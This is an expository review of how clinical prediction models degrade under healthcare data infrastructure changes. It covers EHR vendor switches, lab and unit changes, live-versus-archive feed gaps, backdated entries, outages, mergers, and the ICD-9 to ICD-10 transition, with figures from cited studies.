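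Automatic methods worked less well than grouping by experts. One method matched the items' written descriptions to a standard medical vocabulary, which helped the logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but not the other two models. Compressing the 181 items into 68 statistical components gave worse results than using the raw items. Even with the experts' groups, the LSTM's performance fell by 0.13, so a correct mapping does not protect every model.

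Later work on the same switch gives some support for common definitions. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) trained models on 12,518 CareVue patients and tested them on 7,762 MetaVision patients, using the same clinical variables for both. Summaries of how each patient's measurements changed over 48 hours improved predictions across the switch, much as they did within a single system.

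### Moving a whole hospital to a new vendor

The Boston switch affected only intensive care. Bates and Ratwani (2023) point out in *Electronic Health Record Transitions* that replacing an entire hospital's record software is more complicated because the software connects to the laboratory, radiology and many other applications. At each connection, an item can change its name or stop arriving.

The U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs is replacing software it built itself with a commercial product, Oracle Cerner. Its medical center in Spokane, Washington, switched first, in October 2020. *User Experiences of Transitioning From a Homegrown Electronic Health Record* is based on 122 interviews with 26 employees there. They were cautiously optimistic at first, but up to a year after the switch they still described the software as a poor fit for how the department gives care. Staff who work around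 a system may record care differently, which would change a model's inputs even if engineers had mapped every item correctly from the old system to the new one.

Most research on such moves has examined something other than their effect on prediction models. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a systematic review, found 40 publications, most of them about single sites. Fifteen concerned clinical care outcomes, and others covered topics such as providers' opinions or hospitals' bond ratings. The Boston study is still the clearest evidence of the effect on prediction models, and it covers one switch at one hospital.

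### Changes to a single item, unit or test

Smaller changes can happen at any time without a new record system. Clalit, an Israeli health insurer and care provider, uses a model with 48 features to predict hospitalization over the next year. In March 2023 the laboratory changed its test kit for LDH, an enzyme that leaks from damaged tissue, and the reported values shifted. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit detected the change by monitoring the model's inputs. Analysts then ran the model every three months on both corrected and uncorrected values. After 18 months, the shift had changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1 percentage point for about 1%.

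These effects are small because LDH had little weight in the model. They grew gradually even though the test kit changed all at once, probably because a patient's stored LDH value changes only when the patient is tested again. An abrupt laboratory change can therefore look like slow drift in a model's scores.

A unit error does more damage but is easier to notice. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, describe software that converts hospital records into standard formats. In one set of records from the University of Colorado, they found a temperature column labeled Celsius whose values made sense only in Fahrenheit. Suppose a logistic model adds 0.3 to its sum for each degree Celsius above 37. If it reads a normal 98.6 °F as Celsius, it adds 18.5, which raises almost any patient's risk to nearly 100%. Unnecessary conversions can also cause errors. In the Boston hospital's records,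 twelve laboratory codes appeared to mix incompatible units, but a manual check indicated that they were different notations for the same quantity, so converting the values would have made them wrong.

Heart rate in Boston got a new item number but kept its meaning. An item's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of forecasting answers on a hospital assessment form, reports that the form changed once during the study and that one item, suspicion of infection, is not comparable between versions. Grouping items by name would merge the two versions and hide the change. In a third type of change, the item and its meaning stay the same but staff record it more or less often. Nestor and colleagues found that staff in Boston suddenly began recording one blood pressure item more often in 2004, four years before the new software.

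Insurers depend on laboratories in the same way, as the kidney function results in Ji and colleagues' scan of claims showed.

### Splitting the gap between archive and live feed

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured the second kind of infrastructure change at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their model is a logistic regression that estimates each inpatient's daily risk of infection with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea. They trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, using 8,070 yes-or-no features. It ran daily on live data from July 2020 to June 2021, but the staff treating the patients did not see its scores.

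The training data came from a research archive. Each night, software copied new records from the live system into one database and later into a second, and the whole process took between a day and a week. That was too slow for daily predictions, so the team built a live feed with a delay of less than eight hours. The feed still relied on the archive for some of the patients' older history.

If the model scores worse live than it did in the archive the year before, either the year or the feed could be responsible. Ötles and colleagues separated the two with a third dataset. After the live year ended, they extracted the records of the same patients again, this time from the archive. If p stands for the model's accuracy on a dataset, adding and subtracting the accuracy on this third dataset gives:

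p(archive 2019–20) − p(live 2020–21)
= [p(archive 2019–20) − p(archive 2020–21)] + [p(archive 2020–21) − p(live 2020–21)]

The first bracket compares two years using the same archive, so it measures the effect of time. The second compares two versions of the same patients' records, so it measures the effect of the feed. Because a lower Brier score is better, the signs are reversed for that metric so that a positive number always means a loss.

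| | Archive 2019–20 | Archive 2020–21 | Live 2020–21 | Loss from time | Loss from feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 | −0.005 | 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.023 | 0.003 |

The data feed reduced the model's ability to rank patients by more than the overall loss of 0.011, but patients in the later year were slightly easier to rank, which offset part of the drop. Ötles and colleagues suggest that pandemic precautions cut the number of infections caught in the hospital, so a larger share of the remaining infections could be predicted from patients' own histories. Nearly all of the loss in the Brier score came from changes over time.

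The evidence for the AUROC loss is weak. Only 157 patients became infected in the first year and 188 in the second, and the 95% interval for the total loss includes zero (−0.033 to 0.056). The feed's share of the loss was not statistically significant either. These intervals may be wider than necessary because the team resampled each dataset independently. The two versions of the 2020–21 data contain the same patients, so resampling them in pairs would probably measure the feed's effect more precisely. The interval for the Brier loss, however, excludes zero (0.016 to 0.110).

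Only 0.7% of stays led to an infection, so a forecast that gave everyone a 0.7% risk would have a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's Brier score was 0.163 even in the first year, so its predicted risks were far higher than the actual risks. Infected patients can contribute at most 0.007 to the Brier score, so most of its 0.023 rise must come from higher predicted risks for patients who did not become infected. The predictions were never usable as probabilities, and they moved further from the actual risks over time. This matters for alerts because, with a threshold that the team had set on 2018–19 predictions, the share of flagged patients who became infected fell from 3.6% to 2.6%.

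This method would also classify the two kinds of infrastructure change differently. If Michigan had replaced its record software between the two years, the effect would have appeared in both 2020–21 datasets. The formula would have counted it as an effect of time, even if neither the patients nor their care had changed.

### Which inputs differed

Ötles and colleagues compared the two versions of the 2020–21 records and found that 77% of the features differed on at least one patient-day, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The risk scores from the two versions had a correlation of 0.9.

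To see which differences mattered, the team took the live data for July to December 2020 and replaced one group of features at a time with its archive version. The live model's AUROC over that period was 0.769, and it rose to 0.787 with the archive's medication history. The archive's data on medications during the current stay raised the AUROC by 0.005, and its data on patients' locations in the hospital raised it by 0.003. Archive laboratory results, past diagnoses and vital signs made the model very slightly worse.

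Although the medication history covers the 90 days before the current stay, it was not settled in the live version, which had to join old records from the archive to recent ones from the faster feed. The live version also used an administrative code to decide which earlier visits counted as hospital stays, and that code can change after the visit. The gain of 0.018 is larger than the feed's full-year loss of 0.016 because the periods differ. Gains from separate swaps also need not add up to the total.

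Some other differences came from the team's own software. Both routes received the same location information from the record system but transformed it differently, a mismatch that engineers can fix. Others occur because staff keep updating a record after the model has read it. Doctors cancel medication orders or change their dates, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can arrive up to a day after the result. Ötles and colleagues replaced medication orders with records of the doses that nurses gave, which come later but change less.

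### Backdated entries

Many entries have two times, one for when something happened and one for when the computer received it. Albu and colleagues describe a nurse who enters a wound observation at 10:13 but records its time as 8:20, roughly when the nurse saw the patient. Anyone who later reconstructs a 9:00 prediction from the archive will include that observation, although a live model could not have used it. The recorded time may also be wrong. *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering* (2026) found that in operating rooms, longer delays before nurses entered data were associated with more errors in the recorded times.

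Yang and colleagues measured how much harm backdating can do. They used the Boston hospital's records of 131,007 patients who stayed at least three days, 3.2% of whom died in the hospital or within about a day of leaving. They fitted logistic regressions under different rules about which data the models could use. One rule allowed only data available at the moment of prediction. Another treated every diagnosis code from the stay as recorded at admission, as happens when software gives undated codes the date of the stay. The table gives the AUROC six hours after admission.

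| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Only what was available | 0.642 |
| Only what was available | Only what was available | 0.829 |

A team that trained and tested a model on backdated records would expect it to be almost perfect and find that it performed poorly. The drop of 0.323 would appear on the first day of live use, so it is not caused by aging. Of that drop, 0.136 is performance that was never achievable, because the best model built without backdated codes reached only 0.829. The other 0.188 was lost because the model had learned to rely on codes that coders assign after discharge, and it made poor use of the data available in live use.

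Ordinary laboratory delays did much less harm. Yang and colleagues trained models using the time of each event, without checking when the result became available, and these models came within 0.012 of the models trained on available data. One reason is that few results are pending at any moment. In *MILM* (2026), which makes predictions 24 hours into an intensive care stay, about 3.3% of laboratory values and 13.5% of radiology notes had not yet reached the database. The missing entries are mostly from the last few hours before the prediction, when new results tend to be most useful.

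### Delays and outages

The age of the data a model reads depends on how the hospital's systems deliver them. At one hospital system, a model that predicts how long an operation will last received new entries about three minutes after staff made them, according to *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model*. Its weekly error stayed between 47% and 58% of the surgical schedule's error. At UCLA, a model that predicts deaths after surgery gets an updated list of patients every 15 minutes, but software extracts most of their clinical data only every six hours, according to *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model*. A patient can therefore appear on the list with data that are several hours old.

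Some entries also change after they arrive. *Assessment of the integrity of real-time electronic health record data* (Liu, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) compared daily copies of the Yale New Haven hospital system's database over three weeks in 2025. On a typical day, the identification numbers of 642 patients changed, as did the demographic details of another 488. Discharge times and status took four to seven days to stabilize. A readmission model that runs on the day of discharge may use details that staff later correct, and a monitor that counts readmissions too early may use the wrong discharge dates.

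Insurers wait 90 days to a year or more for usable claims data, according to Liu and colleagues. If an insurer trains its cost model on complete years of claims but scores members on recent claims, a person whose hospital bill has not arrived looks healthier than an identical person in the training data.

Feeds can also stop. Michigan's live system produced no scores on 10 of 356 days because the feed that reports admissions, transfers and discharges had a problem between mid-December 2020 and February 2021. The outages had little effect on average, but the live and archive scores differed by more than 0.5 for 46 stays, and 41 of those included many days on which the system had failed.

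Pike simulated a milder fault, in which the model still runs but recent data are missing. The models use data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death, and Pike tested them on 43,878 patients at 204 hospitals. Deleting the last 12 hours of measurements worsened predictions more than deleting the same number of measurements at random. Pike measured this with log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions more heavily and was about 0.29 on complete records. For a model that used patients' measurements and their trends, deleting the last 12 hours raised log loss by 0.007 more than random deletion did. For a model that also used how often and when staff took measurements, it raised log loss by 0.032 more. The second model is affected more because an outage changes the recorded timing of measurements while care continues as usual.

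A hospital can look for signs of these faults without waiting for outcomes. To detect changes in workflow or system settings, *Validation is not enough* tracks the share of missing inputs, the delay in the data and the availability of each feature. A daily count of empty values would have revealed Boston's missing heart rates at once, but not the fault in Clalit's LDH values, which were all present.

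### Live tests at other hospitals

Two other hospitals have compared models in the archive and in live use. For *DEPLOYR* (2023), Corbin, Maclay and colleagues trained twelve random forests at Stanford on records from 2015 to 2021. When a doctor orders a blood test, each model predicts whether the result will be abnormal. The team ran the models silently for five weeks in early 2023. All twelve had a lower AUROC live than in the archive, by between 0.01 (calcium) and 0.08 (sodium), with an average loss of about 0.05. Corbin and colleagues list three possible causes: changes over time, data that looked available in the archive but were not, and imperfect matching between the two sources. They could not separate the effects of these causes because they had no second archive extract for the same five weeks.

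*Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, built at a London hospital group, that predict which patients will need intensive care after planned surgery. Adding up the predictions gives a forecast of the number of beds needed. One model used 31 routine features, such as laboratory results and the type of operation. The other could also use staff assessments before surgery and the destination staff had planned for the patient. The assessment and booking fields were 85% to 95% complete in the archive but 45% to 55% complete in the live data, because staff had not yet filled them in. Laboratory results were equally complete in both.

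On archived data, the richer model forecast bed demand better at two of the three sites and tied at the third, but in live use the simpler model was better at all three. At the largest site, the richer model's typical error (the root mean square error) rose from 0.98 beds on archived data to 1.37 in live use, while the simpler model's rose from 1.10 to 1.28. The hospital's own bed requests had the lowest error on archived data, 0.96, but their error rose to 1.64 in live use. The live test lasted three weeks and included only 81 admissions to intensive care, so the exact errors are uncertain. The reversal is still plausible, because the features that gave the richer model its advantage were the ones missing from the live feed.

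### Is a hospital merger an infrastructure change?

When two hospitals merge, the smaller one often moves to the larger one's record software, and the larger one's models start to score the smaller one's patients. Whether this counts as an infrastructure shift, which leaves patients and care unchanged, depends on the model. The merger is mainly an infrastructure shift for the smaller hospital's old model, which now gets data on mostly the same patients from new software, as in Boston. The larger hospital's model still uses data from the same software but is applied to new patients, so for that model the merger is mainly a change of patients and care.

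The distinction is harder to draw in data because hospitals differ in both software and care. Nestor and colleagues mention an earlier study by Gong and others that used the CareVue and MetaVision periods to represent two separate institutions. The same records can serve as an example of a change over time or of a move between hospitals.

A model that Pike trained on the Boston hospital's MetaVision records had an AUROC of 0.870 on later patients there and 0.819 at the 204 other hospitals, although death rates and ages were similar. Software can rename columns, but it can't recover distinctions that were never recorded. Pike mapped the variables by hand but left ventilation out of the shared features, because the other hospitals' records did not allow a comparable definition of a period on a ventilator.

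How staff take measurements is partly a matter of infrastructure and partly a matter of care. Information about how often and when staff took measurements improved the Boston model's predictions for later Boston patients but gave no clear benefit at the other hospitals. A merger can cause the same problem. If nurses at one hospital check blood pressure every hour and nurses at the other check it every four hours, a long gap between readings means something different at each, even if both use the same software.

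Hospitals that use the same record software can still get different results from the same model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled tests of models from Epic, a large American vendor of record software. Epic's end-of-life care index had an average AUROC of 0.76 in three outside studies, compared with 0.89 in the company's own tests. Differences between the three studies, rather than chance, accounted for almost 97% of the variation in their results. Disease rates and workflows differ between hospitals, and *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* notes that even translating data into a standard laboratory vocabulary can introduce errors.

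The Michigan method can still roughly separate the loss of accuracy caused by different patients and care from the loss caused by a new record system. In a hypothetical merger, the larger hospital's model has an AUROC of 0.80 on its own patients. Analysts convert the smaller hospital's old records into the same format by hand, and the model's AUROC on them is 0.76. After the smaller hospital moves to the new software, the AUROC on its live data is 0.71. The drop from 0.80 to 0.76 comes from different patients and care, plus any mistakes in the conversion. The further drop to 0.71 comes from the new system and feed only if the smaller hospital's patients and routines stayed the same. Mergers often change those too, for example by moving all heart surgery to one site. A cleaner test would compare the model's scores from the old and new systems for each patient who was in the hospital on the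 day of the changeover and whose condition both systems recorded.

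## Revisions of the diagnosis codes

A revision of the diagnosis codes can change the categories as well as their names, so a feature based on the old codes may have no exact counterpart in the new ones. Heart rate, by contrast, remained the same measurement when Boston's new intensive care software gave it a new item number. The World Health Organization maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and individual countries adapt it. American providers used the ninth revision from 1979 and switched to the tenth on 1 October 2015. In the private insurance claims that Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) analyzed in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, 99.8% of the diagnoses from that October already carried the new codes.

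The move to ICD-10 increased the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to about 68,000. As Mainor, Morden and colleagues (2018) explain in *ICD-10 Coding Will Challenge Researchers*, the old codes made it hard to tell care for a new fracture from follow-up care for one already treated, and the new codes record the difference. Some of the new codes also combine two conditions, such as diabetes with kidney damage.

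### When a code disappears

A hypothetical hospital uses a logistic regression to predict inpatient deaths. The model adds 0.8 to the log-odds of death for any patient whose records from the past year contain a certain ICD-9 code for diabetes. From 1 October 2015, providers no longer use that code, but nobody updates the model. A patient with diabetes and a predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Without the 0.8, the log-odds are −2.19 and the predicted risk is about 10%, although the patient is just as ill.

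Suppose 200 of the hospital's 1,000 patients have diabetes and a 20% risk of death, and the other 800 have a 10% risk. With the old codes, the model correctly predicts 120 deaths and has an AUROC of 0.58. After the switch, the old diabetes code is gone, so the model gives every patient a 10% risk. It predicts 100 deaths when 120 occur, and its AUROC falls to 0.50 because all patients have the same score. With an alert threshold of 15%, the hospital would have flagged all 200 patients with diabetes before the switch and none afterward.

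The revision causes both covariate shift and concept shift, even though the patients and their treatment have stayed the same. The share of patients with a recorded diabetes code falls from 20% to zero, which changes P(X). Because the group without the code now includes people with diabetes, its death rate rises from 10% to 12%, which changes P(Y|X).

The codes change in a day, but a model that uses the past year of records loses accuracy gradually. A patient whose last visit was in September 2015 still has an ICD-9 code in the one-year window in November, and the last old codes leave the window only in October 2016. Until then, the model underestimates the risk of patients with diabetes who have seen a doctor only since the switch, while those with older visits still get the 0.8 for diabetes. Insurers that used calendar years had a similar mixture for 2015, with nine months of old codes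 and three of new ones.

### Translating old codes into new ones

A table that lists the new equivalent of each old code is only a partial remedy, because few codes match exactly. US health agencies published such tables, the General Equivalence Mappings, to support the switch. Ellis and colleagues put the share of ICD-9 codes with a one-to-one equivalent at 5%, while *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) cites 24.3% for exact matches. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of a match, but by either one, at least three quarters of the old codes have no exact counterpart.

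The difficulty of translating codes depends on the direction. If one old code became four new ones, a program can convert any of the four back into the old code, which restores the feature an old model uses. In the other direction, an old record does not show which of the four codes would have applied, so it cannot be used to train a model on the new detail. Combination codes are hard to translate in both directions. Under ICD-9, a provider could record diabetes and low blood sugar as two separate entries, while ICD-10 has a single code for both. The separate entries do not show whether one condition was a complication of the other.

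Finer codes also leave fewer patients per code. In the Boston hospital's records, about 18,000 of the 26,000 ICD-10 codes in use appear fewer than ten times, according to Liu and Nguyen. Statisticians cannot estimate a reliable weight from so few patients. Many models therefore use groups of codes instead. The broadest groups are the ICD's own chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. Other systems sort the codes into a hundred or more narrower categories.

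### Sepsis models before and after the switch

The best-known measurement of the effect on a model comes from *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022). The paper, a collaboration with the health news outlet STAT, tested how commercial sepsis predictors might lose accuracy over time. The vendors, Epic and Dascena, had not released their models, so the team built its own from the vendors' published feature lists, using records of about 50,000 intensive care patients in Boston from 2008 to 2019. Epic's list has more than 40 features, including laboratory results, drug orders and diagnoses of chronic illness, while Dascena's has only age and six vital signs.

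Each model used up to 24 hours of data to predict whether sepsis would begin six hours later. The team trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which processes the hours in sequence, on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients. It then removed the nine chronic conditions that depended on ICD codes, such as diabetes and heart failure, from the inputs and retrained the models. The table shows the AUROC for the models with Epic's features, averaged over three training runs.

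| Model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network without codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression with codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression without codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The network with codes lost 0.204 in all, and the network without them lost 0.045. Most of the difference appeared in 2014–16, the period that contains the switch, when the network with codes lost 0.145 and the other hardly changed. This timing is strong evidence that the codes caused that part of the drop.

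The logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without codes, so the codes do not explain its decline. The study's conclusion that the new codes were a major cause of decline therefore holds for only one of the two models with Epic's features. The codes also do not explain the last step in the table, in which all four models lost between 0.05 and 0.06. Some of that loss may come from a change in when staff took bacterial cultures, which affects the recorded start of sepsis.

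The diagnosis codes added little to the network's accuracy when the team mixed all years together for training and testing. The network scored 0.787 with them and 0.783 without them. Evidently, a feature that contributes almost nothing can still greatly reduce accuracy when it stops working, at least in a flexible model that combines it with other inputs. The scores of the networks that used only Dascena's features, without the codes, fell from 0.723 to 0.707.

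These results are weak evidence of how the commercial products behaved. Yang, Karstens and colleagues could not find some of Epic's features in the Boston data. They also did not retrain the models or translate the codes, as a vendor or hospital might have, so they measured the harm from leaving a code change unrepaired. They had no refitted model for comparison, so the models' age may not explain all of the final drop.

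### Mortality models with codes grouped into chapters

Grouping codes into chapters should hide much of the renaming, because a heart failure code belongs to the circulatory chapter in both revisions. Fernández-Narro tested this on 239,246 adult admissions to the same Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, of which 2.9% ended in death. Most features recorded whether an admission had a code from a given chapter of diagnoses or procedures, and a few recorded facts such as age and sex. To keep the two revisions comparable, the study merged their chapters into one list and split one very large group of procedures into 13 parts.

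For each of the 12 years, the study trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model, which builds many small decision trees one after another. It then tested every model on every year. The models generally did best when their training and test years fell on the same side of the switch, even though the death rate was stable throughout. A steady loss of accuracy with age would have produced the best scores for neighboring years, including the two years on either side of the switch.

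The dates in these records are approximate. The public data place each admission in a three-year window, such as 2014–2016, and a published rule then assigns it to a single year, which can be off by a year in either direction. Some admissions from 2015 or 2016 are therefore labeled 2014, which would explain why the break in the data appears around 2014. Fernández-Narro warns that this dating may make the break look sharper than it was. Mixing the years within a window makes them look alike, so a gradual change can appear as a step at the window's edge.

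Repeating the analysis with the original three-year windows led to the same conclusions. The study therefore gives good evidence of a lasting difference between the early and late years, but weaker evidence that it arose in October 2015. Its significance tests do little to establish the date. They check whether grouping the 12 years into two clusters by their data gives similar clusters to grouping them by the models' performance. Two measures that both drifted slowly over the decade would also divide into early and late years and pass the test.

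Changes in the chapters' shares of records are stronger evidence that the codes are responsible. Cardiovascular procedures and a group called "other procedures" had a larger share under ICD-9, and imaging procedures had a larger share afterward. The hospital is unlikely to have changed its care that much so quickly, so some of the same care probably falls under different chapters in the new set. The link with death also changed for a few chapters.

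A typical bedside model would probably lose less accuracy. These models used almost nothing but codes as inputs, so they had no blood pressure or laboratory results to compensate when the codes changed. The codes also came from the admission whose outcome the model was predicting, so a model running during the admission could not have used them.

### How much the categories jumped

Ellis and colleagues measured the effect on the categories, using claims for more than 18 million privately insured Americans under 65. For each month from 2010 to 2017, they counted the people with at least one diagnosis in each category. They fitted a straight line to each series, adjusting for season and allowing the line to jump and change slope in October 2015. They did this for the WHO chapters, the condition categories that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses in risk adjustment on the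 public insurance marketplaces, and the categories of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which researchers and insurers widely use.

| Grouping system | Categories | Jumped by 20% or more at the switch | Off the old trend by 20% or more at the end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO chapters | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| HHS | 127 | 20 (15.7%) | 30 (23.6%) |
| AHRQ | 282 | 46 (16.3%) | 61 (21.6%) |

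The people in the data hardly changed in age, sex or type of insurance at the switch, so a sudden change in their health cannot explain such jumps. Payment incentives are also an unlikely cause, because these insurers rarely paid more for sicker members.

In the HHS system, the rate of diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92% after the switch to ICD-10, from about 28 to 53 people per 10,000 members a month. The rate of diabetes without complications fell by 19%, from about 117 to 94. The combined rate barely changed, from 144 to 147, so many patients appear to have moved from one category to the other. The main reason was the new combination codes, since HHS had placed the single code for diabetes with low blood sugar among the complications, whereas patients with two separate ICD-9 entries had often counted as uncomplicated. A cost model that gave complicated diabetes a higher weight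 would therefore have predicted higher costs for patients whose health had not changed.

The number of patients classified as having a heart attack rose by 131% in the HHS system but did not change meaningfully in the AHRQ system, although both systems classified the same claims. HHS had begun to include non-ST-elevation heart attacks, a common type that AHRQ had counted all along. Any model with a weight for the HHS category would have applied it to a much broader group of patients than the one used to estimate it.

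The stability of the WHO chapters seems to contradict the Boston result. One difference is that Ellis and colleagues looked only at diagnoses, while several of the largest shifts in Boston were in procedures. In the insurance claims, 11 of the 19 chapters still showed a small but statistically significant break from a straight line. A model that relies on many chapters can lose accuracy from changes well below 20%.

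Within the Veterans Affairs system, medical centers that adopted the new codes on the same day differed widely in how much their use of equivalent codes changed. A national insurer's correction for the switch could therefore be right on average but wrong for a particular hospital.

### The first years with new codes

Some of the change came later, as doctors and coders got used to the new set. Ellis and colleagues found that several of the more specific codes were rare in 2015 and 2016 and became common only in 2017. These included new codes for preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. After an initial jump, recorded diagnoses of diabetes with chronic complications rose another 24% relative to their old trend over the next 26 months, partly because providers increasingly used new codes for diabetes caused by drugs or chemicals.

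There is little direct evidence of how accurately people coded in that period. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* describes a February 2016 survey of 38 billing companies, in which 14 had the impression that accuracy had not changed, 11 that it had improved and 7 that it had declined. The review also cites a consulting firm's study of Maryland hospital records from the first nine months, in which reviewers recommended coding changes in 16% of cases. That figure alone does not show how many of the errors were new.

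Coding under ICD-10 seems to have improved slowly in Switzerland. *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time* reports that between 1999 and 2003 the codes in Swiss hospital data captured a slightly larger share of cases for most of the conditions studied, while the average number of diagnosis codes per record rose from 2.99 to 4.91. Practice with the new codes may be one reason, but hospitals also employed more professional coders over those years, and some moved to a payment system that rewarded fuller coding.

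A hospital that refits its model on the first year of new codes trains it on early coding habits. If those habits then change, as they did in the United States by 2017, the refitted model starts to go out of date for the same reason as the old one.

### Does mapping solve the problem?

Mainor and colleagues tested three ways to translate the codes on all Medicare hospital discharges from 2012 to 2015. They compared how often each condition appeared in the last quarter of 2015, the first with ICD-10, and in the same quarter of 2014. They then subtracted the average change between the last quarters of earlier years to remove ordinary trends.

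The first method used Medicare's own definitions of chronic conditions in both code sets. Chronic lung disease rose by 3.2%, depression fell by 1.8%, and heart attacks stayed level. The second applied the General Equivalence Mappings to two lists of conditions that researchers use to adjust for how ill patients are. On one list, unexplained changes ranged from −7.4% to +8.5%, and on the other, psychoses rose by 10.9% and irregular heart rhythms fell by 8.9%. For the third method, Mainor and colleagues used definitions that Canadian researchers had built with software and clinical judgment. These definitions still produced a jump of 8.5 percentage points in dementia, so the careful work changed which conditions jumped but did not remove the jumps.

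Some mappings contain fixable mistakes. In one version of Medicare's definitions, asthma jumped by 20% because three codes that belonged with chronic obstructive lung disease were counted as asthma. Removing them eliminated the jump, and Medicare's data warehouse corrected its definition in November 2017. For most other conditions, two clinicians on the team examined the individual codes and found nothing to correct.

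Changes of this size matter much less than a vanished feature. In the simple case of the invented hospital, if a mapping recovers the diabetes code for 180 of the 200 patients, the model predicts 118 deaths when 120 occur, compared with 100 without the mapping. Its AUROC is 0.57, compared with 0.50 without the mapping and 0.58 originally. A mapping works less well when it puts the wrong patients into a category, as happened with complicated diabetes, because their predicted risks or costs then move in the wrong direction.

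Two studies of real models are consistent with this favorable view. *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data* used hospital codes to fill gaps in a registry that included patients with acute heart disease, then predicted deaths over the following year. The model had an AUROC of 0.784 with ICD-9 codes and 0.788 after adaptation to ICD-10. *Pediatric Complex Chronic Condition System Version 3* (Feinstein, Hall and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt a widely used list of serious childhood illnesses because thousands of new or related codes had appeared since 2015. The old and new lists explained differences in length of stay and deaths about equally well across 7.2 million hospital stays.

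One reason for this stability is that seriously ill patients usually have several relevant codes. Removing the code for a feeding tube from the children's list affected 38,499 cases in one year of data, but 90% of them still qualified as seriously ill through another diagnosis. Coarse markers are therefore less affected by errors in single codes than models with a separate weight for each code.

However, neither study followed an old model across the switch. The registry study compared two versions of a model, and Feinstein and colleagues fitted new regressions for every year. Both therefore show that accurate models are possible in the new codes, but not that translating the codes keeps an existing model accurate. A direct test would take one model from before October 2015 and compare its accuracy on later patients with unmapped codes, with mapped codes and after refitting. *External validation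 of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* retested published models and lists among its limitations that the switch and the translation of the databases into a common format could both have lowered the scores.

According to *medicalcoder*, which introduces software for identifying chronic conditions, existing programs typically handle either ICD-9 or ICD-10, so researchers have to reconcile mixed records by hand. Mapping old codes to new ones keeps a model's inputs from going empty after a revision, and for common, broadly defined conditions it probably solves most of the remaining problems. It cannot add detail that the old codes lacked, or correct for differences between hospitals and changes in coding habits.

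### Models that use the structure of the codes

Newer models try to depend less on individual codes. Many are foundation models, which developers first train on large numbers of records without a particular outcome in mind and then adapt to specific predictions. These models usually treat each code as an unrelated symbol. In *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead added the broader groups to which each code belongs, so that a rare fracture code shares information with other fractures of the same bone. This significantly improved predictions in 26 of 28 comparisons. They translated the ICD-9 codes into ICD-10 beforehand and did not test the models across time, so the study does not show whether this approach would have reduced the effect of the 2015 switch.

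Another approach is to represent each code by its written description, so that what a program learns about an old code can also apply to new codes with similar descriptions. Liu and Nguyen did this with a program that assigns ICD codes to hospital notes. Adding ICD-9 records to the training data raised its score on rare ICD-10 codes from 8.4 to 10.7 out of 100, on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong codes. That score is still very low, and assigning codes is a different task from predicting outcomes.

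Moving a foundation model between hospitals gives some idea of how well it works with codes that were not in its training data. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) applied models trained at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, to the Boston records. The models did not recognize 69.8% of the entries. Their best average AUROC over 13 prediction tasks was 0.815, compared with 0.842 for models trained on the Boston data from the start. The loss of 0.027 is small for such a large mismatch, but it reflects differences in patients and care as well as unfamiliar codes.

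### Revisions every October

The US version of ICD-10 changes every year on 1 October. The 2025 revision added 487 diagnosis codes, revised 38 and deleted 28, according to the American Hospital Association's coding newsletter (AHA). ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* lists 190 new, 4 revised and 30 deleted codes for the 2026 revision. The full set has about 75,000 codes, so each revision affected less than 1% of it.

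A small revision can still affect a common feature. Until October 2026, one code covered adults with a body mass index of up to 19.9. Murphy's *New 2027 ICD-10 codes are out* reports that two codes have replaced it, one for values of 18.4 or less and one for 18.5 to 19.9. A frailty model that uses the old code will treat very thin patients as if their low weight had not been recorded. This is easy to fix by mapping both new codes back to the old one. A model that uses the new distinction has to wait for new data, because the old code did not separate dangerously low weights from other low weights.

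Other new codes move patients out of an existing group. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Syndrome*, which uses ICD codes to define the stages of a combined heart, kidney and metabolic disease, lists codes for type 2 diabetes in remission and for classes of obesity among the recent additions. If a program recognizes diabetes from a fixed list of codes, patients in remission may drop out of the group when their doctors start using the new code. The framework reduces this ambiguity by tying its definitions to the code set that took effect in October 2025.

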